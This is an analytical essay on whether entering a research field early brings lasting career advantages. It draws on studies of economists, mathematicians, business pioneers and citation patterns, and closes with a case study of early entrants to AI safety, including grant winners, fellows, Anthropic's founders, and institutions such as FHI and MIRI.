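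Oyer (2006), in *The Macro-Foundations of Microeconomics*, examined whether such effects last among academics. He studied 2,393 economists from seven American doctoral programmes who looked for their first jobs between 1979 and 2004. Each autumn, these programmes compiled a book of CVs of the students about to look for work, so Oyer's list was made before anyone knew how they would do, and it included those who later left academia. He traced their careers through online CVs, membership directories and publications.

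Universities advertise more jobs in some years than in others. Oyer found that when the number of academic jobs rose by 10 percent of its 1980 level, a graduate's chance of starting in a tenure-track post (one that can lead to a permanent position) at a top-50 university rose by about 3 percentage points. On average, about 30 percent of graduates started in such a post. Three or more years later, those who graduated in the better year were still about 1.8 points more likely to hold one.

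Dividing 1.8 by 3 gives 0.6, so for people whose first job depended on the state of the market, starting at a top-50 university raised the chance of being at one later by about 60 percentage points. The margin of error is huge, from about 3 points to the maximum possible. Oyer's estimates using other measures of the market were 42 and 56 points. He describes the effect as lasting anywhere from three to fifteen years, though it seemed to weaken somewhat with time.

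The calculation assumes that people who graduated in good years were no more able than other graduates, and that market conditions affected their later careers only through their first job. Oyer found some support for the first assumption. The number of students looking for work was unrelated to demand, and the state of the economy when they began their doctorates did not predict how good their first jobs were.

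The effect probably lasted because economists seldom moved up. In a typical year, 98 or 99 percent of those in top-50 posts had also held one the year before. In the wider labour market, people can recover by changing employers. Oyer cites a study of Canadian college graduates in which the loss of income from graduating in a recession faded over about ten years, mostly as people moved to better-paying firms.

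A lucky start also seems to have made people more productive. Oyer estimated that starting at a university ranked around 30th rather than around 50th led to roughly one extra paper over ten years, for someone who would publish 10 to 15. The statistical evidence for this was weak, but a larger study by Conley, Önder and Torgler (2012), *Are all High-Skilled Cohorts Created Equal?*, found that among 9,368 economists from 127 American institutions, both men and women published more if they had looked for academic jobs when conditions were good.

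Timing is harder to separate from ability when it also affects publication records. If early entrants to a field publish more because their posts gave them lighter teaching and better colleagues, comparing only people with equally good records would hide part of the benefit of entering early. A fair adjustment for ability has to use evidence from before they entered.

Differences between graduates still seem to have mattered more than the year they graduated. At one of the seven programmes, 42 percent of graduates started in top-50 posts, while at another only 6 percent did. Oyer estimated that a year with 30 percent more advertised jobs would have raised a graduate's chance of such a post by only about 9 percentage points. The gap between programmes must partly reflect their reputations, so it does not measure ability alone, and Oyer says his data cannot show exactly how much luck matters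 relative to skill. He thought that a few superstars would get top offers in any year, that some others would never suit a research post, and that luck decided the careers of the people in between.

Employers also correct some of their early mistakes. Oyer (2006), in *Ability and Employer Learning*, presents evidence that employers improve their estimates of economists' ability early in the economists' careers, and that this affects where the economists end up.

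### Generations of scientists

Levin and Stephan (1991) studied whether scientists' achievements depend on their age and generation. They combined repeated surveys of scientists who held doctorates with the scientists' publication records. Because they followed the same people over time, they could separate the effect of growing older from the effect of generation.

Levin and Stephan found that the most recently trained scientists were not generally the most productive, despite having learned the latest methods. They also found that productivity changed with age in five of the six areas they studied, the exception being particle physics. Comparing early and late entrants at one moment would therefore mix up the effects of age and timing.

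Levin and Stephan's 1992 book, *Striking the Mother Lode in Science*, put more weight on timing. According to Colander's review, they argue that being in the right place at the right time often makes a scientist's career. They also conclude that generations of scientists differ in quality. These two effects are hard to separate, because a generation that finds plenty of good posts may come to look more able than one that does not.

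Youth could also make it harder to tell lucky timing from ability. Stephan (2012) says that younger scientists are more likely to make exceptional contributions, though they need not be extremely young. If a new field attracts mostly young people, some of its early successes may be due to their age rather than to the field being new.

### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Bad timing can also affect people who have already started their careers. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studied what happened when many accomplished competitors suddenly arrived.

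The Soviet government had restricted contact with Western scientists for decades, and Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Hardly anyone had foreseen the collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with this competition in mind.

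Borjas and Doran followed 29,392 American mathematicians who had published between 1970 and 1989. They scored how closely each person's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), then compared changes in output after 1992. Mathematicians who scored 1 lost 0.13 papers a year relative to those who scored 0. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published in that time. But the average American thesis adviser scored only 0.09, so the typical loss was far smaller.

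Borjas and Doran also found the effect among the 10 percent most cited papers of each year. Mathematicians in the quarter most exposed to Soviet competition published nearly a fifth fewer of these papers after 1992, while the number hardly changed for the least exposed quarter.

Borjas and Doran found that losses in output, relative to before the collapse, were at least as large in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s. They suggest that academics find it very hard to return to publishing after some years away from successful research.

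The effects differed greatly by career stage. Compared with no match, a perfect match with Soviet subjects roughly tripled the rate at which mathematicians with less than ten years' experience stopped publishing for good, but it had no significant effect on those with at least twenty years' experience. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institutions if their own had hired a Soviet émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move.

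Two equally able people in the same subject could have had very different careers because one started in 1970 and the other in 1988. The most likely reason is that the older mathematicians mostly had permanent posts. But they had also survived twenty years in the profession, so they may have been unusually determined or productive before the émigrés arrived.

The important advantage of entering a research field early may be getting a secure post before competition increases. This need not depend on citations or reputation. If so, an early entrant who was still on a temporary contract when the field began to grow would benefit little.

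### What happened to business pioneers

Businesses provide a useful test of survivorship bias because old newspapers and trade magazines often mention companies that later failed. Studies in the 1980s found that pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, held about 30 percent of their markets. Many of these studies used a database that left out failed companies. The companies in it also described themselves, and 52 percent said they were pioneers.

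In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead searched articles and books for the first company to sell each product, relying where possible on accounts written at the time. In the 36 product categories they analysed most closely, 47 percent of the pioneers had failed, meaning their original brand was no longer sold in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent with the failures included and 19 percent without them. Only 11 percent of pioneers still led their markets, compared with almost half in the earlier database.

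Leaving out failures therefore accounts for about half the difference between the old estimate of 30 percent and the new one of 10. Golder and Tellis think the rest is probably due to earlier researchers misidentifying the pioneers. For example, one earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before it.

Successful companies can thus become known for having been first, much as Fitch and Margoliash did with their evolutionary tree. If colleagues identify a field's founders by thinking of its most famous members, early entrants will seem to have done well whether or not being early helped them.

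Golder and Tellis suggest that companies might do better to enter a market later. They compared pioneers with "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow. The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, yet 53 percent of them still led their markets and only 8 percent had failed. The comparison is unfair to the pioneers because Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders for having already succeeded, and the pioneers only for being first. To find out whether waiting helps, they would have needed to include all the companies that entered late, many of which presumably failed too.

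Their figures may still overstate pioneers' success, because they cover only products that became well established and leave out companies that pioneered products nobody wanted.

Including the failures does not remove selection effects either. Golder and Tellis cite research suggesting that pioneers may have large market shares because they performed better, not because they entered first. In one earlier study, the advantage of pioneering disappeared after adjustment for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. But this adjustment may remove part of the effect of timing, since being first could help a company improve its product or keep rivals out.

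*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in product categories where newer technology gave later entrants a large advantage. Early entrants to a research field could be vulnerable in the same way if its methods changed quickly. However, Levin and Stephan's results suggest that the latest training is not usually a decisive advantage in science. A scientist can also learn a new method or move to another field more easily than a company can replace its factories.

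### A list made before anyone knew who would succeed

A fairer test of early entry would start with a list of everyone who entered a field in a given period, made before anyone knew who would succeed. The list might cover a class of students, the people at a workshop or the applicants for a grant. The researcher would find out what happened to everyone on it, including those who left the field, and then do the same for a later list made by the same rule. Oyer's books of CVs are lists of this kind, though they cover economists in good and bad years rather than early and late entrants to a new field.

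Researchers should compare the two groups at the same career age. If the early entrants in the invented example joined fifteen years ago, the comparison should use the number of leading posts they held after ten years, which may have been fewer than the 10 they hold now. Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a leading post, and record success outside the field.

The lists need to contain similar kinds of people. Hunter's workshop could provide an early list for bioinformatics, but attendees of ISMB after it had become a large conference would be a poor match, because the people who came to the workshop to plan a new field were probably more committed.

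In a small field, such a test can reliably detect only large differences. If each group has 200 people and 4 percent of late entrants succeed, the success rate among early entrants would have to be nearly three times as high for a study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 5 and 4 percent would take almost 7,000 people in each group, far more than any small field contains. A study that finds no significant advantage for early entrants may therefore have missed a modest one.

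Using a fixed list of entrants deals with survivorship bias, and comparing them at equal career ages deals with unequal career lengths, but selection effects remain. A study can reduce them by comparing people who had similar records before they entered the field, or by finding a chance event that led some people to enter sooner than others. Without either, the remaining gap between early and late entrants will overstate the value of timing if young fields attract abler people, and understate it if they attract people who could not get posts elsewhere.

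## What growth and established leaders do to newcomers

Any advantage from entering a field early may not last as more people join. As a starting point, Newman's citation formula describes what would happen if preferential attachment were the only process at work. With the values he fitted to papers on network theory, the average paper cites about 23 others. The table applies those values to a field that grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000.

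| | 1,000 papers | 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth paper, expected citations | 227 | about 1,400 |
| Tenth paper, share of all citations | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Hundredth paper, expected citations | 32 | 227 |
| Median paper, expected citations | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The tenth paper's lead over the median paper grows from about 220 citations to about 1,400. Its share of all citations still falls by more than a third, because its citations grow about sixfold while the field's total grows tenfold.

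The median paper is roughly the 500th when the field has 1,000 papers and the 5,000th when it has 10,000. As the field grows from the first size to the second, the 500th paper's expected citations rise from 4.6 to about 60, so growth benefits everyone already in the field.

A newcomer's prospects therefore depend on how much the field grows after they arrive. In a field that doubles in size every two years, the latest paper's expected citation count after ten years is about 89. If the field takes ten years to double, the expected count is 4.6.

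Real fields differ from the formula in ways that could help or hurt newcomers. Old papers go out of date, which leaves more room for new ones. But people who have too much to read may rely on papers they already know.

### The most-cited papers in large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

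The ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans correlated each year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for fields with 100,000.

The top papers also took a larger share of the citations. When electrical and electronic engineering had about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent. The share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent.

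In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer each year. Newman's claim that an early advantage can last forever may therefore be more plausible for a few famous papers than for early papers in general.

New papers in large fields had a smaller chance of ever reaching the top 0.1 percent, and the few that did usually got there faster. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, a successful paper from 1980 typically took about nine years, which is consistent with readers gradually finding it through other papers' reference lists. In fields with 100,000 papers a year, it took less than a year. Good work by an unknown author may therefore have little time to gain attention in a large field.

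Chu and Evans suggest two reasons for these patterns. Readers who cannot keep up rely on well-known papers, so authors present their work as an extension of those papers. New ideas also compete with so many others that none holds people's attention long enough to spread. The citation data fit this account. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, and the share of disruptive papers was 49 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year but 13 percent in fields with 100,000.

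Veteran researchers cite in much the same way as newcomers. Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 1 percent of papers. The field's size at the time of the citation mattered far more than its size when the author entered.

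It is less clear how much of the stability is due to size. Large fields are often old ones, and a field may settle on its main papers as it matures. After adjusting for subject and year, Chu and Evans found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between one year's ranking and the next by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of maturing did. The unadjusted figures imply an increase of nearly 0.25, so most of the apparent effect of size seems to come from time or differences between subjects. Chance may explain some of the rest. In a small field, the 40th and 50th most-cited papers may be only a citation or two apart, so their order can easily change.

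A field can keep making progress even when its list of most-cited papers is stable. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way of measuring small quantities of protein. It has topped the list every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans accept that the field has hardly been stagnant.

### Can growth alone favour old papers?

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *The Gerontocratization of Science*. They assembled 16 collections of papers from 1980 to 2019, on subjects ranging from grammar to neuroscience. In all of them, the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year as time went on.

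The team also found that the average age of elite papers, those that together received 80 percent of a year's citations, rose by almost five years over the period. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the data include only papers from 1980 onwards. In 1985, for example, no paper in the data could be more than five years old.

On average, new papers received more citations in their first two years than earlier papers had, and fewer of them had no citations. It seems to have become easier for a new paper to get some attention but harder for it to become a classic.

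Houssard and colleagues simulated a growing literature to test whether growth alone could favour older papers. Their model has two urns. The first holds cited papers, with one ball per citation, and the second holds new papers that have not been cited. For each reference in a new paper, the model draws from the first urn 80 percent of the time and from the second 20 percent of the time. Papers that remain uncited for more than two years drop out. The team ran the simulation 100 times at each growth rate, ending each run at 50,000 papers.

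The faster the literature grew, the more unequal citations became and the less the list of top papers changed. Authors always gave 20 percent of their references to uncited papers, but with faster growth there were more uncited papers for each of those references. Few of these papers received enough early citations to catch up with the established ones.

The simulation shows that growth can entrench old papers, but the team acknowledges that it does not show how much growth contributed to the real change. All the simulated papers are also equally good, so a new one cannot break through on merit.

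### People who start in the same year

Sun, Caccioli and Livan (2023) found in *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* that newcomers' careers have become less rigid, though a stable list of top papers might suggest otherwise. They studied more than 5 million authors in 57 disciplines who began publishing between 1986 and 2008, and compared each only with others who started in the same discipline and year.

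The team ranked the people in each of these entry cohorts twice, by citations to the papers they wrote in their first five years and by citations to those they wrote in the next five. In later cohorts, people moved further between the two rankings, so early success was a weaker guide to later success. Citations within cohorts also became more equal until about the 2003 cohort, then less equal again.

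The top tenth was an exception. Its members were about 19 percentage points more likely to stay there than the team's model of movement through the rankings predicted, and this gap did not shrink over the period. The bottom tenth was also unusually stable, though less so. Most movement occurred in the middle.

These results are compatible with a stable list of top papers. Suppose a field's founders wrote ten papers that each collect 1,000 citations a year, and the people who joined in 2005 each collect between 10 and 50 a year. The newcomers could constantly change rank among themselves without any of them overtaking a founder. Sun and colleagues found signs of such a divide when they ranked all active authors regardless of when they started, with inequality rising after 2000 in a plurality of disciplines.

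The comparison that matters to a newcomer depends on their goal. Candidates for a first job mostly compete with people who started at about the same time, so changes in rank within that cohort matter most to them. Someone who hopes to run an institute or a grant programme may have to compete with the field's founders.

More movement does not necessarily mean more opportunity, because people would also change places more often if citations came to depend more on luck, such as which large team someone happened to join. The study included only people who published in both five-year periods, which would exclude most people who gave up research early.

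Some evidence suggests that careers are less open in very large disciplines. Chemistry and physics, two of the three largest in the study, were among the five with the least movement. But engineering is larger than physics and was near the middle, and astronomy, which had the least movement, is much smaller.

### Papers in growing topics

Newcomers can gain from a topic's growth even if they never catch up with the founders, because more papers appear that might cite recent work.

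In *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, Sjögårde and Didegah (2021) studied about 94,000 papers from 2015, covering more than 4,500 topics in eight disciplines, including education and geology. They measured a topic's growth by dividing its output in 2016–2018 by its output in 2013–2015. In all eight disciplines, papers in faster-growing topics had more citations by March 2021, after adjusting for the journal and the numbers of authors and references.

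Growth may not have caused all of the difference, since an exciting paper can draw people into a topic. The study also compares papers in different topics, not early and late papers in the same one. A newcomer to a fast-growing topic may do better than someone who joins a slow-growing one, but still fall further behind the topic's earliest entrants.

### When a leader dies

Leaders may also discourage people from entering their field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) investigated this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by looking at what happened after eminent life scientists died.

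The team listed 12,935 elite life scientists, of whom 452 had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these 452 had led in the last five years of life, the team used PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other papers with similar words and keywords. Each group of papers formed a small subfield, with an average of 76 papers by the time of the death. The team compared these subfields with similar ones around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Output in the two sets of subfields had followed similar trends until the deaths.

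After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more. After five years, the outsiders' gain made up for the collaborators' decline.

The number of outsiders' papers that ranked in the top 1 percent for citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. The outsiders' papers dealt with the subfield's main questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's direct competitors.

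The increase was small in absolute terms. Outsiders published a little over three papers a year in the average subfield, so an 8.6 percent rise amounts to one extra paper every three or four years.

Few of the 452 leaders were in a position to keep outsiders away by blocking their grants and papers. In their last five years, only three had sat on the NIH panels that assess grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. After the death of a leader who had been cited more than the median for the group, outsiders' output in the subfield rose by 13 percent. In the other subfields it rose by about 4 percent, which could be chance.

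A leader's collaborators may have helped keep outsiders away after the leader's death. In the subfields of the more eminent scientists, outsiders' output rose by about 14 percent where few collaborators had served on grant panels, but did not rise where more had. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

The dead scientists were not necessarily early entrants, and life scientists tend to work in small, fairly independent groups. Founders of a young field might have more direct control if it had only one or two funders. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that some gatekeeping could be useful at the start, when people need to agree on assumptions and methods before they can build on each other's work.

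A leader's departure may also do little to help junior researchers. The outsiders in this study did not publish more in total after the death, which suggests they shifted effort from research already under way. A newcomer who waits for the founders to retire may find that established scientists from neighbouring fields take the founders' place.

### Starting again in a new subfield

A newcomer can also become an early entrant by moving into a new subfield. Suppose 1,000 papers on a new topic appear in a field that already has 10,000. By the time the last one appears, Newman's formula gives the tenth of these papers about 0.5 expected citations if authors treat the topic as part of the existing field, but about 227 if they treat it as separate and cite only each other.

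Most new topics probably fall somewhere between a separate start and a continuation of an older field. Physicists' work on network theory came close to a separate start, while research on adult neural stem cells remained part of an older field.

Founders can also move into new subfields, as Barabási did with his 2011 paper on controlling networks. An established researcher can put students and money into a new topic as soon as it looks promising, while a newcomer may first have to find a supervisor or funder who will allow it.

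Changing topics often early in a career also seems to go with a weaker record. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. Those who switched topics often in their first twelve years tended to publish fewer papers over their careers, while frequent switching later on went with higher output. Frequent switchers had fewer citations per paper at every career stage.

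Zeng and colleagues suggest that researchers who switch subjects often may be less likely to look like leaders in any one of them. But people may also switch because their work is already going badly, in which case switching didn't cause the problem. The study also doesn't show that moving once into a young subfield and staying there is a mistake.

### When a subfield stalls or collapses

An early lead can also lose its value if people stop working on the subject. Sjögårde and Didegah mention the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record that appeared in 2005. It set off a rush of papers, but the boost to citations was short-lived. In Newman's model, if a field merely stops growing, the early papers keep their place and the latest ones never get the citations that further growth would have brought.

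A collapse can be more damaging. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, looked for sudden losses of attention in 28,504 biomedical subfields, defined with the same PubMed method. They compared each subfield's citations with those of two years earlier and called a fall a collapse if it was among the worst 0.5 percent of all two-year changes. By the end of 2019, about one in six subfields had collapsed. Because the cut-off is relative, this share does not show how common serious collapses are. With a cut-off of 0.1 percent, it drops to about one in thirty.

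Research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells is an extreme example. Piero Anversa, who led much of the early work, sat on the boards of leading heart journals and on several NIH grant panels, which gave him direct influence that most of the 452 life scientists lacked. Other laboratories could not reproduce his group's results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. The loss of confidence also hurt researchers who had studied the subject more rigorously.

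Kang and colleagues found that subfields were more likely to collapse when their citations came mainly from a close-knit group of authors. If a subfield's work had spread among different groups of scientists one standard deviation less widely than average, its odds of collapse were 74 percent higher than if the spread had been one standard deviation above average. Collapses were also more common where star scientists had written a larger share of the papers. Someone thinking of joining a fast-growing topic could check whether anyone outside the founders' circle is using its results.

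Early entrants may suffer less than later ones when a subfield collapses. People who had published in a subfield shortly before it collapsed wrote fewer papers over the next five and ten years than those who had published there earlier. The collapse may not be the reason, since the earlier group may already have been more productive or had more secure posts.

Funding also declined slowly. More than 80 percent of the collapsed subfields received some new grants afterwards, and established researchers were probably better placed than newcomers to win them. These subfields were small enough that many people could presumably move to a neighbouring topic. Newcomers would have a harder time if a whole field collapsed before they had found a permanent post.

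## What became of the early entrants to AI safety

In this section, early entrants are people who were working on AI safety by the end of 2018, about four years before the release of ChatGPT brought the subject to wide attention. Many of the field's leaders entered when it was small, but a fair test of how early entrants fared requires lists made before anyone knew who would succeed. Two such lists are the 37 winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and the seven doctoral students whom Open Philanthropy chose as its first AI fellows in 2018.

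Some people on these lists are now very influential. It is much harder to tell whether they owe this to entering early, because no comparable group of later entrants has had as many years to succeed.

### How the funders chose

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that tries to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. Its 2015 grants followed a conference in Puerto Rico that January and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) names every winner and the size of each grant. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, describes its fellows in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*.

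| | FLI grants, 2015 | Open Philanthropy fellows, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | About 300 | More than 180 |
| Winners | 37 | 7 |
| Share of applicants who won | About 12% | Under 4% |
| Total awarded | About $7 million | About $1.2 million over five years |

Both funders tried to pick the most promising applicants, so their winners should have done better than average even if the money and the timing made no difference. A near-miss comparison could help, but it would require the funders' rankings and the names of the people they turned down.

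The two lists are also connected. Daniel Dewey helped FLI run its competition, and Open Philanthropy then hired him as its programme officer for AI risk. In that role he handled the 2018 fellowships. Open Philanthropy had also contributed $1,186,000 towards FLI's grants. Aditi Raghunathan, one of the 2018 fellows, was a student of Percy Liang, who had won an FLI grant. Open Philanthropy notes that one of the 2019 fellows was a student of Stefano Ermon, another FLI winner.

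So within a few years, early entrants to AI safety were training and selecting the next group, much as the first heads of computer science departments had done. But Liang and Ermon both taught at Stanford, whose students would probably have done well in such a competition whoever advised them.

### The 2015 grant winners

At least four of the 37 grant winners later founded or co-founded an organisation or university centre devoted to AI safety.

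| Grant winner | Position in 2015 | Grant | Founded or co-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley | $342,727 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Owain Evans | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford | $227,212 | Truthful AI |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student, Stanford | $88,050 | Transluce |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, Berkeley | $50,000 | Alignment Research Center |

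Four is a minimum, and a full count would have to sort all 37 people into those who lead, those who work in the field without leading, and those who left. Some are easy to classify. Long Ouyang joined OpenAI and became first author of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, so he worked in the field without founding anything. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist, went to run AI research at JPMorgan Chase.

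Whether other cases count depends on the definition of AI safety. Liang set up a centre at Stanford that studies large AI models, including their risks, and Vincent Conitzer started a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon on cooperation between AI systems. Counting both would raise the total to six.

The definition also affects how many of the 37 count as early entrants. FLI described its winners as working in "the new field of AI safety research", but they included Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist already eminent for other work, who wanted to hold a one-day summit on AI and employment. According to the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, other winners planned to study how to keep control of machines more capable than people. Only about a dozen of the projects were clearly about such machines. Russell, Evans and Christiano are all in this smaller group, so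 the share who went on to found an organisation is at least 11 percent under FLI's broad definition and about 25 percent under the narrow one.

At least a dozen of the 37 were full professors by 2015. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and his reputation must have made it easier to open a research centre in 2016. The other three founders in the table were still students or had recently finished their doctorates. They fit the idea of cumulative advantage better, since they had little reputation when they started.

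Christiano has probably gained the most influence of the three. At OpenAI, he led work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

Even Paul Christiano's case is hard to classify. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center. His profile with the training programme MATS, also titled *Paul Christiano*, says that he "previously ran" it, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that Jacob Hilton runs it now. A count of people who head organisations might therefore leave Christiano out, although he may have more say over AI safety as a board member than he had as a director.

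His $50,000 grant was one of the smallest. The largest, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. Bostrom's institute at Oxford has since closed. Two cases are too few to show much, but a large early award did not guarantee a lasting position.

The obvious later group to compare them with is the winners of a similar competition in 2023, but a fair comparison will have to wait until the 2030s because those winners have had only three years. Of the four founders in the table, only Russell, who was already famous, had founded his organisation within three years of the FLI grant.

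### The first fellows

The seven fellows of 2018 were at similar career stages, so they are easier to compare than the FLI winners. They had broad freedom to choose their research, and most were not working on anything that people outside machine learning would recognise as AI safety. For example, Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat leading professionals at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier was modelling how people learn language.

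Several early entrants had successful careers, but not necessarily in safety. Brown joined OpenAI and became known for his work on AI reasoning. Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she has continued to study how to make machine learning reliable. She leads a safety team if that work counts as safety research. Chris Maddison became a professor at Toronto and was already supervising one of the 2020 fellows when Open Philanthropy announced them.

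The ten members of the 2020 class included Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and Ethan Perez, who went on to lead a safety research team at Anthropic. There is no sign that the 2018 class produced more leaders than the 2020 class, though it should have if timing were decisive.

The groups are too small to support a stronger conclusion. If each of the seven 2018 fellows had a 35 percent chance of leading a safety organisation or team under even the loosest definition, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. If exactly two of the 17 fellows in the 2018 and 2020 classes became leaders, chance alone would put both in the 2020 class about a third of the time.

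The year of a fellowship is also a poor guide to when someone entered the field. Hendrycks was publishing on how to detect a model's mistakes by 2016, so he was an early entrant despite being in the later class. A better comparison would use the date of each person's first work on safety, though that again requires deciding what counts as safety work.

### The authors of a famous paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes early entry look far more rewarding, though its authors are a biased sample. Five of the six have founded organizations. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, John Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI, and Steinhardt and Christiano are two of the four founders from the FLI list. The sixth, Dan Mané, is much less prominent in the field.

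People remember this paper because it succeeded. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) describes it as a foundational text of the field, along with an essay that Christiano published the same year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, also published a technical agenda in the summer of 2016, but hardly anyone would choose its four authors as examples of early entrants. A fair sample would include everyone who published on AI safety that year.

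"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may also have become more famous because of its authors' later careers. Azoulay and colleagues found a similar effect in the life sciences, where an appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute brought more attention to a scientist's recent papers. Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems," now runs one of the largest AI companies, and the paper probably attracts more readers than it would if he had left research.

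These six are not additional evidence either, since two of them are on the FLI list. Most of the six also worked at or had close ties to Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford or Berkeley when they wrote the paper. They had good prospects in machine learning whether or not AI safety grew.

### Anthropic's founders

Growth can shrink early entrants' share of a field's citations, but it cannot dilute the control of Anthropic's seven founders over their company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, a company belonging to the founders gets a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, however many other shares exist.

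The founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98 percent and still keep their votes. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the price of $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set in November.

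This control has limits. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and this power does not expire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

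This is the clearest case of lasting control by early entrants to AI safety, but cumulative advantage alone did not produce it. Legal rules now protect the founders' position, and would do so even if their reputations declined. Citations and grants offer no such protection, because later researchers and assessors can change their minds.

It is also uncertain how much of the founders' control came from their early interest in safety. Amodei and Olah had worked on safety for years, but by the time the seven started Anthropic in 2021, some of them were also among the few people who had built very large language models. Jared Kaplan had helped show how such models improve with size, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Those skills would have been valuable to any AI company. Anthropic is an extreme success, so its founders are not representative of early entrants in general.

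### Early institutions that closed or changed course

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centers for research on the risks of advanced AI. According to the institute, in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. The faculty later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. AI safety was growing quickly throughout, so lack of interest in the subject cannot explain the closure. The institute depended on a host with other priorities, much as bioinformaticians depended on departments that did not value their work.

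Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute for 19 years before it closed, slightly longer than Conte and Taulbee ran their computer science departments. The closure did not necessarily harm the institute's researchers. Evans, for example, worked there before he set up his own organisation.

MIRI stayed open but changed its focus. For many years it worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, form beliefs about itself and cooperate with others. Its 2015 FLI grant paid for such work, including simple models of an agent that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize public communication and policy over technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year.

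Researchers still disagree about whether the programme was a mistake. In the comments on *what just happened a retrospective of ai alignment*, an early contributor to the programme says it has little connection with the AI systems companies now build, and calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter, responding to similar doubts, says that physics also looked confusing before anyone understood it, and that only a few people have seriously tried to find a comparable theory of intelligence.

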